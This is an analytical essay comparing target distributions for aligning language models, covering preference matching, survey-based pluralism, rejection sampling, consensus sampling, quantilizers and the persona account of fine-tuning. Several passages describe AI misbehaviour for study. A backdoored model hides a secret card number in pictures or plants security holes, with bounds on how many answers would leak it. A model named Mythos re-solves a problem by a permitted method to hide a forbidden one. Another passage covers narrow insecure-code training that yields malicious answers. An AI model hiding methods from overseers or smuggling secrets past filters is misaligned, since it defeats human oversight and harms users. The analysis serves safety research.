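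The first attempts at training with this objective produced unnatural text. OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, reached a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual penalty. The entropy bonus strongly favours nonsense, as a rough count shows. OPT has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about e^2165 possible texts of 200 tokens. If sensible writing leaves about seven choices per token, only about e^389 of them are sensible. A sensible text would have to score nearly 1,800 points more than a nonsensical one for the two kinds to be equally likely overall, but a 70-to-30 preference corresponds to a difference of only 0.85 points.

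The revised method brings back the reference model as a filter, applying the entropy bonus where the reference model's probability is above a threshold and the usual KL penalty elsewhere. The thresholds that worked best were between 0.1 and 0.5. At most three complete answers can each have a probability of 0.3 or more, so the program presumably applies the threshold token by token. If so, the proof about complete answers does not apply to it.

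Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers to each prompt and computed the KL divergence between the trained model's odds and the reward model's. The average fell 29% for Llama-2-7B, from 2.23 to 1.57 nats, and 41% for OPT-1.3B, from 1.16 to 0.68. Even 0.68 is far from a match, since a model that always chose one of two answers the reward model rated equally would score ln 2, or 0.69. In the OPT run, the replies also more than doubled in length, and their entropy fell slightly. The measure compares single texts, whose odds under a language model are nearly always extreme, and it tests agreement with the reward model, not with people.

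Preference matching has the wording problem too. If tea replies have three times as many wordings as coffee replies, and each wording keeps its score, the 7 to 3 odds in favor of coffee become 7 to 9.

More basically, a popular answer can be wrong. If 30% of raters prefer a reply with the wrong date for a battle, a model that matches raters' preferences gives the wrong date 30% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore require matching only for questions with no single correct answer. Even for those questions, matching may not be what users want. If 70% of users prefer coffee and 30% prefer tea, a model that always suggests coffee pleases 70% of them, while one that suggests coffee 70% of the time and tea otherwise pleases an average of 58% (0.7² + 0.3²).

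### Weight by a population's opinions

Raters judge answers that a model has written. A survey instead records what people would say themselves. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population G if, for a given prompt,

q(y) = the share of G who would answer y.

They have in mind uses such as piloting a survey or simulating a society. Because common opinions can be harmful, they suggest combining the rule with a limit on which answers are reasonable. This amounts to restricting G's distribution instead of the base model's.

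The base model's odds roughly follow this rule. Pretraining fits the model to the people who wrote its training text, but someone who wrote a thousand pages counts a thousand times as much as someone who wrote one. How closely does this weighting resemble a real population?

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tested three base models and their post-trained versions on 59 questions from a 2019 American survey about the economy. In one test the models answered as interviewees, in their own words, and a second model sorted the replies into the survey's four options. In the other, the models estimated the percentages directly. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers, for the whole public and six groups within it:

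| Model | Base, interviewed | Post-trained, interviewed | Base, estimating | Post-trained, estimating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Post-training made the interviews much less representative, mainly because the replies became so alike. But the base models were not very representative either. They scored about the same as giving each of the four options 25%, which would have scored 0.271. On a measure that treats "agree" as closer to "strongly agree" than to "disagree", they beat this equal split in 20 of 21 comparisons. The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, whereas the post-trained models doubled them.

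The best score, 0.142, came from Claude Opus 4.6 when it estimated the percentages. A developer who wants answers in a population's proportions might therefore do best to ask a strong model for the percentages, use an ordinary program to draw an opinion at random using those percentages, and have the model write it up. If real survey data exist, training on them also helps. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) trains a model on both the answers and how they shift from one group to another, and reports needing up to 69% less real data across five surveys.

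A good score on such tests can mislead. *Speak vs. Know* (2026), which compares a model with 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey, warns that two distributions can have similar shapes but different most common answers. Splits of 51 to 49 and 49 to 51 are only 0.02 apart. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, recommends checking separately for missing minority views. A model that was accurate except that it never expressed an opinion held by 5% of people would be only 0.05 from the truth, closer than any model in the table. The review also notes that the human percentages are estimates, which vary with the wording of the question and the order of the options.

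Matching a population's distribution of answers is also a different task from predicting each member's answer. If 70% of a group would say yes, the best guess for each member is yes, but together those guesses predict that 100% would say yes. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports a possible example of this conflict, though both changes it measured are within the margin of error. On one question, placing the respondent's political party first in a formal prompt raised a Gemini model's agreement with individuals from 0.476 to 0.510, where 1 is perfect agreement, but also increased the distance between the predicted and actual distributions from 0.103 to 0.126.

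None of these tests can settle which population to match. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target would be for a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and note that for many open-ended questions no data exist on how often people give each answer. If 45% of people in one town would say coffee and 80% in another, the rule gives a different model for each town, and a user from a third town has no reason to accept either.

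### One question under each rule

| Rule | Coffee | Tea | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's odds | 90% | 10% | Nothing further |
| Equal weight, two drinks | 50% | 50% | A list of meanings |
| Equal weight, coffee and three teas | 25% | 75% | A list of meanings |
| KL-regularised training, β = 1 | 95.5% | 4.5% | People's comparisons |
| Preference matching | 70% | 30% | People's comparisons |
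| Opinions of the first town | 45% | 55% | A survey there |
| Opinions of the second town | 80% | 20% | A survey there |

Equal weight suits searches where someone will check many answers and needs only one to work, such as finding a proof or a drug candidate. Ten draws at the base model's odds include at least one tea reply 65% of the time, and ten draws at equal odds almost always do. Preference matching suits questions of taste where the whole collection of answers matters. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish and needs to know whether its customers are split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. Survey proportions suit simulations of a named group but would be a strange basis for medical advice.

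The base model's odds have an advantage in open-ended writing because nobody can list the meanings of all possible stories or survey the public about them. The rival rules also depend on the base model more than is apparent from their formulas. Someone can decide that half the replies should recommend tea, but a language model still has to write those recommendations, and it determines how they are framed.

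A developer can sometimes avoid choosing the odds of each answer by having the model give several in one reply. Sorensen and colleagues call a model that presents every reasonable answer "Overton-pluralistic", after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trained models to give several answers at once on medical diagnosis and programming tasks. Ten replies with three answers each contained nearly twice as many different answers as thirty replies with one answer each. Giving several answers works for a list of possible diagnoses but not for a short story, and the model still has to put one answer first.

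## The argument for the restricted distribution, premise by premise

The base model's odds come free, whereas every rival weighting needs further information. That makes the restricted distribution convenient, but its defenders need the stronger claim that it is the right target. We can set out the case for that claim as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether an answer is acceptable depends on that answer alone, and a filter can check it.
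2. The base model's odds among acceptable answers are worth keeping.
3. Of all the systems that give only acceptable answers, the one that changes the base model least is the safest.
4. Training a model to behave acceptably has the same effect as conditioning the base model on acceptable behaviour.
5. Therefore developers should aim for the restricted distribution, and ordinary training will bring them close to it.

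In its strongest form, the argument supposes a developer who knows which answers are unacceptable but has no other reliable knowledge of which answers are better. Such a developer should rule out the unacceptable answers and leave the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. The argument does not assume that the base model is fair or wise. The premise about training matters only to someone who wants a trained model, because rejection sampling can sample from the restricted distribution without any training.

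### Judging answers one at a time

A filter that checks biographies one at a time can correct the skew towards male surgeons only by rejecting good biographies. A defender of the premise can reply that the developer should have filtered sets of biographies instead. Suppose a publisher orders biographies in sets of ten and accepts only sets with exactly five about women. If the biographies come from the restricted distribution, where 22.2% are about women, 3.9% of the sets pass. Each biography in an accepted set has a 50% chance of being about a woman, and the relative odds of any two biographies of women are the same as in the base model. Restricting whole sets therefore gives the same even split as exponential tilting.

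This works for the publisher, who receives all ten biographies and has the resources to generate about 26 sets for each set accepted. It is much less useful to a service that answers ten strangers separately, which would have to delay every answer until all ten were ready.

Other faults lie within a single answer, but no inspection can find them. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives the examples of a security hole planted in a long program and a secret message encoded in an ordinary-looking picture. It cites proofs that both can be undetectable from the output alone, even with the help of a superintelligent AI. The acceptable set still exists, since a program either has the hole or does not, but the assumption that a filter can check whether an output belongs to it fails.

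Their method, consensus sampling, compares the probabilities that several models give to the same answer. The developer supplies k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, a program picks a model at random, draws a draft from it and computes the draft's probability under every model. It accepts the draft with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

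If R rounds pass without an acceptance, it returns nothing.

The chance of drawing a particular draft is the average of its probabilities under all k models, and the chance of drawing and accepting it in one round is the average of the s lowest. For an unsafe draft, this second average cannot exceed the average under the s safest models. Over R rounds, the total risk is therefore at most R times the average risk of those s models, however one defines "unsafe".

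Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 prompts with Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates pictures. Two of the three sources were ordinary, and the third hid a made-up 20-digit card number in its pictures. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 of them. Picking a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time, but consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned one. It returned no picture for 37% of the prompts when limited to one round, and a picture for every prompt when allowed four rounds.

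The test was easy because the two ordinary sources were the same model, so their probabilities were identical, and the third assigned its own picture a probability of one, which made the picture simple to reject. Independently trained models may overlap very little. The overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the answer, and then the program would almost always return nothing. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) halves the number of empty results by tossing a coin to decide whether to return a rejected draft instead. This gives up part of the protection, because in the picture test with one round, two thirds of the rejected drafts would contain a hidden number.

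The guarantee also applies to each answer separately. With four rounds, one answer can leak at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, of a secret. The card number is 67 bits, so leaking it would take at least 29 answers, which is not many for a busy service. Kalai and colleagues also concede that no set of unsafe outputs can represent harms such as disparities between groups, so their method does not correct the surgeons' skew.

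Consensus sampling doesn't keep any one model's odds. Suppose one model recommends coffee 90% of the time and tea 10%, another recommends each half the time, and each drink has only one possible reply. With s = 1, each drink's share of accepted replies is proportional to the lower of its two probabilities, which is 50% for coffee and 10% for tea. The odds of coffee to tea are therefore 5 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 in the first model and 1 to 1 in the second. A developer who fears hidden faults therefore has a reason to depart from the base model's odds even among answers that look acceptable.

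### What the base model's odds carry

The plainest reason to keep the base model's odds is fluency. A filter for harmful content accepts nonsense, and only the base model's low probabilities keep nonsense rare. Another reason is variety, which most training methods reduce. Keeping the odds can also preserve calibration, meaning that stated probabilities match real frequencies. Pretraining minimises the average of −ln p(y|x), which is lowest when the probability of each continuation y equals its frequency after x in the training text. If 70% of the texts with a certain opening continue in one way, the ideal model gives that continuation a probability of 70%.

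These benefits support only a weaker claim than the premise. A developer can change the odds between coffee and tea while keeping the odds between two wordings of the same advice, as the quota methods do, and the text stays fluent. A model can also be calibrated to its training text without being calibrated to the world. If most articles about a disease describe its severe form, the base model's odds will exaggerate how often it is severe.

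Defending the odds between different kinds of answer requires a further reason. One candidate is that these odds reflect human norms. The Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Alignment By Default?* argues that pretraining gives a model a "normative prior", a rough sense of what counts as a reasonable answer and how help differs from harm. Human writing is full of promises, accusations and excuses, and a model can hardly predict it well without representing the standards people apply in it. In this view, later training selects among dispositions the model already has from pretraining.

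The essay cites a March 2026 study that compared how well base models and their trained versions predicted thousands of human decisions in strategic games. In games with several rounds, where players can reward or punish earlier moves, the base models predicted better by a ratio of nearly 10 to 1. In single-round games, the trained versions did better. The result suggests that a base model's probabilities contain a lot of information about how people treat one another. But when people are likely to retaliate, an accurate model gives retaliation a high probability even if it is a bad idea.

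Cosmos Institute grants that models inherit "all of us", not only the best of us. One of its examples is Mythos, an Anthropic model described in April 2026. In rare cases, Mythos reached an answer by a forbidden method, then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. The essay compares this to a desperate professional taking shortcuts. Mythos had undergone extensive training, so it is only indirect evidence about a base model. Even so, a filter that checked only the second solution would accept that solution.

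The essay also considers the objection that a system can model norms without being bound by them, as an actor can play a saint without being one. It answers that a model of human norms gives later training something to work with. That may well be true, but it is a reason to start from a base model, not to keep its odds. The essay also names two findings that would refute it. One is that a base model's tendency towards human behaviour does not vary with the framing of the prompt. The other is that training can align a system just as easily without any human data. These findings would test whether pretraining contributes to alignment at all, but would not show whether the odds between two acceptable answers are good.

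The main objection to the premise is that the odds record who wrote the training text and how much they wrote. We can write the base model as a mixture of authors,

p(y) = w₁ × p₁(y) + w₂ × p₂(y) + …,

where pᵢ(y) is the probability that author i would give answer y, and wᵢ is the share of such answers in the training text that author i wrote. Suppose patients wrote 80% of the answers to a question about back pain and recommended rest, while doctors wrote 20% and recommended exercise. If both recommendations pass the filter, the restricted model favours rest by 4 to 1. Had the developer counted every medical text twice in pretraining, the odds would be 2 to 1. "Change nothing else" therefore preserves whatever choices someone made earlier about the training text, perhaps without thinking about back pain.

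A defender can reply that any replacement for the base model's odds needs a justification too. There is one for back pain, because doctors know more than patients about which treatments work. Nobody has one for coffee and tea, so a developer who imposes an even split only swaps one arbitrary ratio for another. The premise therefore holds as a default, and it is reasonable to keep the base model's odds unless there is evidence for preferring some acceptable answers over others.

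### The smallest change

Filters miss things, so a developer has reason to ask how much worse a missed fault can become. Let E be any event, such as an answer containing a particular fault. The limit of 1/a on the growth of any single answer holds for E as well:

p_A(E) = p(E and A) / a ≤ p(E) / a.

At the surgeons' acceptance rate of 0.81, a fault in 0.1% of the base model's answers can appear in at most 0.12% of the restricted model's. At an acceptance rate of 0.01, it can appear in up to 10%. It appears this often if the filter accepts every answer that has the fault.

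Of all the systems that always pass the filter, the restricted distribution has the lowest limit on how much any answer's probability can grow. If a system never multiplies an answer's probability by more than c, adding up its probabilities over the acceptable set gives 1 ≤ c × a. So c is at least 1/a, and it equals 1/a only for the restricted distribution. A system that splits biographies evenly between the sexes multiplies the probability of each acceptable biography of a woman by 0.5/0.18, or 2.8. A hidden fault confined to those biographies could become 2.8 times as common, compared with 1.23 times under restriction.

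Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proved a similar limit for what she called quantilizers. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by a score and picks at random from the top fraction q. Taylor wanted an alternative to systems that maximise a score, because a score may omit things that people care about, as when a program told to make money on the stock market causes a crash. If the score is pass-or-fail and q equals the acceptance rate, a quantilizer samples from the restricted distribution. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), picking from the top 10% does at most ten times as much harm, on average, as using the trusted distribution, and picking from the top 1% does at most a hundred times as much.

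*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out when this guarantee is useful. The guarantee protects best when whatever the score omits can only make an outcome worse, or can improve it by no more than a fixed amount. If the omitted benefits can be arbitrarily large, the guarantee disappears. Suppose 1% of a base model's answers do serious harm and another 1% do an equal amount of unexpected good. A filter that rejects half of all answers, including all the unexpectedly good ones and none of the harmful ones, doubles the harm and removes the good that had offset it.

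Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games with flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward and so had an incentive to fall over. Quantilizers did better than systems that maximised the score in all three games. They clearly improved on imitating the human players only in the hopping game, when they picked among the top 1% of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game for which the theory gave a guarantee. The trained networks only approximated the quantilizers, which may partly explain these results.

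The limit weakens with repetition. If a harm needs a particular combination of 20 answers, restriction can multiply its probability by (1/a)²⁰, where a is the acceptance rate. That factor is 68 at an acceptance rate of 0.81 and about a million at 0.5. MIRI likewise notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A system that takes many steps on its own, with a filter on each step, therefore gets much less protection than a chatbot that answers one question.

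All these limits compare the restricted model with the base model, and a base model only imitates the people whose writing it learned from. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to an imitation can permit behaviour the imitated person would never show. Suppose a person never takes some action, but the imitation gives it a probability of 0.1% because the data could not rule it out. The person's KL divergence from the imitation is only 0.001 nats. A system that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person.

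The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how a person behaves and gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. One such hypothesis is that the person will act as usual until some unprecedented event, then pursue a certain objective almost perfectly. This fits all the data so far as well as the hypothesis that the person will always act as usual. Its program is longer only by the number of bits needed to describe the event, the objective and a target level of performance, plus a small constant. If the extra length is Δ bits, the imitator must give the strange behaviour at least 2^(−Δ) as much weight as the ordinary behaviour. A system that adopts the strange behaviour then diverges from the imitator by at most Δ × ln 2 nats over its whole future, which is 13.9 nats when Δ is 20.

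More training data hardly helps. It makes new events more complex, because the simple ones have already happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem is worrying only if the objective is so flawed that pursuing it almost perfectly would be bad. It also applies to an ideal imitator, which no real model is.

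They therefore had Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, continue a conversation between a teacher and a student. They used reinforcement learning to train a copy of the model to write the teacher's lines, with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies and a fixed limit on the copy's total KL divergence from the original. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher fell silent less consistently. A language model judge preferred the original model's conversations to the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time.

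Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns, after which silence was the likely continuation. Longer conversations with the same total limit therefore contained at least as much silence, despite a lower divergence per token. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, Cohen and colleagues also doubt that one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to a student who writes "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the trained teacher diverged more from human behaviour than from the base model. The experiment shows that training can find and amplify simple behaviour to which the base model gives too much probability. It did not test whether near-perfect strategies are generally simple, and the silence it produced was not catastrophic.

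KL divergence is an average, so a small value permits large increases in rare behaviour. The surgeons' restricted distribution is 0.211 nats from the base model. Under the same KL limit, a system that selected for a particular fault could raise it from 0.1% of answers to about 6.5%, while restriction could raise it to at most 0.12%. The restricted distribution is the safest choice because it never multiplies a probability by more than 1/a, which is a stronger reason than its minimal KL divergence.

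That protection depends on the acceptance rate, because a very strict filter is in effect a strong optimiser. A filter that accepted only one answer in 22,000 would move the model as far as the 10-nat teacher, and answers that pass by an odd trick could become the most common kind.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference model. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the person gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks a human for help. With high probability, any system within a given KL divergence of this cautious imitator is also within that divergence of the person. Like consensus sampling, the imitator uses the lowest of several probabilities and must sometimes decline to act. Nobody yet knows how to compute it efficiently.

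### Training as conditioning

Korbak and colleagues proved that the optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning is a conditioned base model. *Aligning language models with human preferences* distinguishes this result from the conditioning hypothesis, the stronger claim that the models developers train are best understood as conditional models. The name comes from *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), in which Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues treat a language model as a predictor of the world whose only information about it is the text people collect. They think conditioning such a predictor may be the safest known way to get very capable work out of it, but they are unsure how well the idea describes models trained on human feedback.

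In their account, conditioning a model on an observation also changes its predictions about the causes of that observation. If we learn that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we should conclude that the treasure is there today. What else changes depends on what the model already represents. A model with little information about Evan Hubinger might attribute his leaving the San Francisco Bay Area to homesickness. If the model had data showing that he grew up there, it might instead assign a higher probability to an earthquake.

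A condition is also limited to what someone could observe. Hubinger and colleagues borrow an example in which a camera films a diamond in a vault. We can condition on the camera showing the diamond, but that condition also holds if a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. Similarly, a developer can condition on an answer passing the filter but not directly on the answer being good.

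When the hidden cause is the author, conditioning on good behaviour changes the mixture of authors. The group-share formula applies to authors too, so restriction multiplies author i's share by aᵢ/a, where aᵢ is that author's acceptance rate and a is the overall rate. Suppose customer-service agents and blunt experts each wrote half of the replies, and the filter accepts 99% of the agents' replies and 90% of the experts'. Restriction then makes the odds 1.1 to 1 in favour of the agents, which few users would notice. If the filter instead rejects any 20-reply conversation that contains a bad reply, it accepts 82% of the agents' conversations and 12% of the experts', so the odds become 6.7 to 1. If 1,000 acceptable replies all count as evidence about a single author, the odds become about 10⁴¹ to 1.

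This last case resembles the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining gives a model a distribution over personas, or characters, and that each training example raises the weight of the personas likely to have produced it. The result is an updated distribution over one character, the Assistant. This character can have traits that nobody requested along with the requested ones. For example, the forum post *LLMs roleplay characters* observes that a cheerful, friendly, helpful person who is careful of the company's reputation evidently "talks in customer service voice all the time."

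Much of the evidence for this account comes from surprising effects of narrow training. Models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests later gave answers that expressed a wish to harm people. Models whose training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code did not, presumably because writing it on request doesn't suggest malice. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, later gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. Researchers have also found that the internal pattern associated with the Assistant already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

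Other evidence suggests that training does more than select a character. In one test by Marks and colleagues, the user told the Assistant that it would get a question about dice if a coin came up heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it came up tails. The user's message stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, whereas across 50 variants its base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. Restricting only the Assistant's replies would not have changed the probabilities of heads and tails. Restricting whole transcripts could have favoured heads, but the odds would have reached 88 to 1 only if the base model answered the poisoning request unacceptably about 99% of the time.

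Marks and colleagues also cite studies that found that a small share of a model's internal features, under 1% in one case, exist only after fine-tuning. They conclude that the claim that fine-tuning is only conditioning is somewhat too strong, though they still find personas useful for predicting what models do. They expect that much more training could weaken the account, but they did not notice this happening in 2025.

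Even if the persona account is largely right, it doesn't support the argument. The restricted distribution keeps the relative odds of the acceptable answers to each prompt, but selecting one character based on thousands of replies changes those odds across all prompts. An expert's blunt reply might be acceptable and still become very unlikely because other replies by such experts were unacceptable. So the better the persona account fits, the less a trained assistant will resemble the base model restricted prompt by prompt.

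Strict conditions can also make a model more likely to imitate authors no developer would choose. Hubinger and colleagues worry particularly about models that predict the output of other AI systems, some of them malign. If a brilliant research paper is more likely to come from an AI than a person, asking for one raises the probability that the model is imitating an AI.

### Where the argument holds

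The argument works best for generating test programs, candidate molecules and formal proofs. A program can check each output, variety is valuable, and rejection sampling requires no training. Acceptance rates are often low, so the limit on missed faults is loose, but that matters little when the checker misses almost nothing.

For stories and everyday advice, a filter can detect most faults by checking one answer at a time, and the base model's odds are a sensible default for choosing among answers that nobody has reason to rank. A developer who also cares about how often the stories feature women needs a quota. In medicine, there is often evidence about which answer is better, so the odds in the training text deserve little weight.

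The argument is weakest for code from a model that may hide security holes, because the filter cannot tell which outputs are acceptable. It is equally weak for systems that take long sequences of actions, because the upper limit on missed faults grows with every step. It also gives little support for ordinary chatbots, because developers produce them by training, and the available evidence suggests that this training changes far more than the probability of an unacceptable answer.
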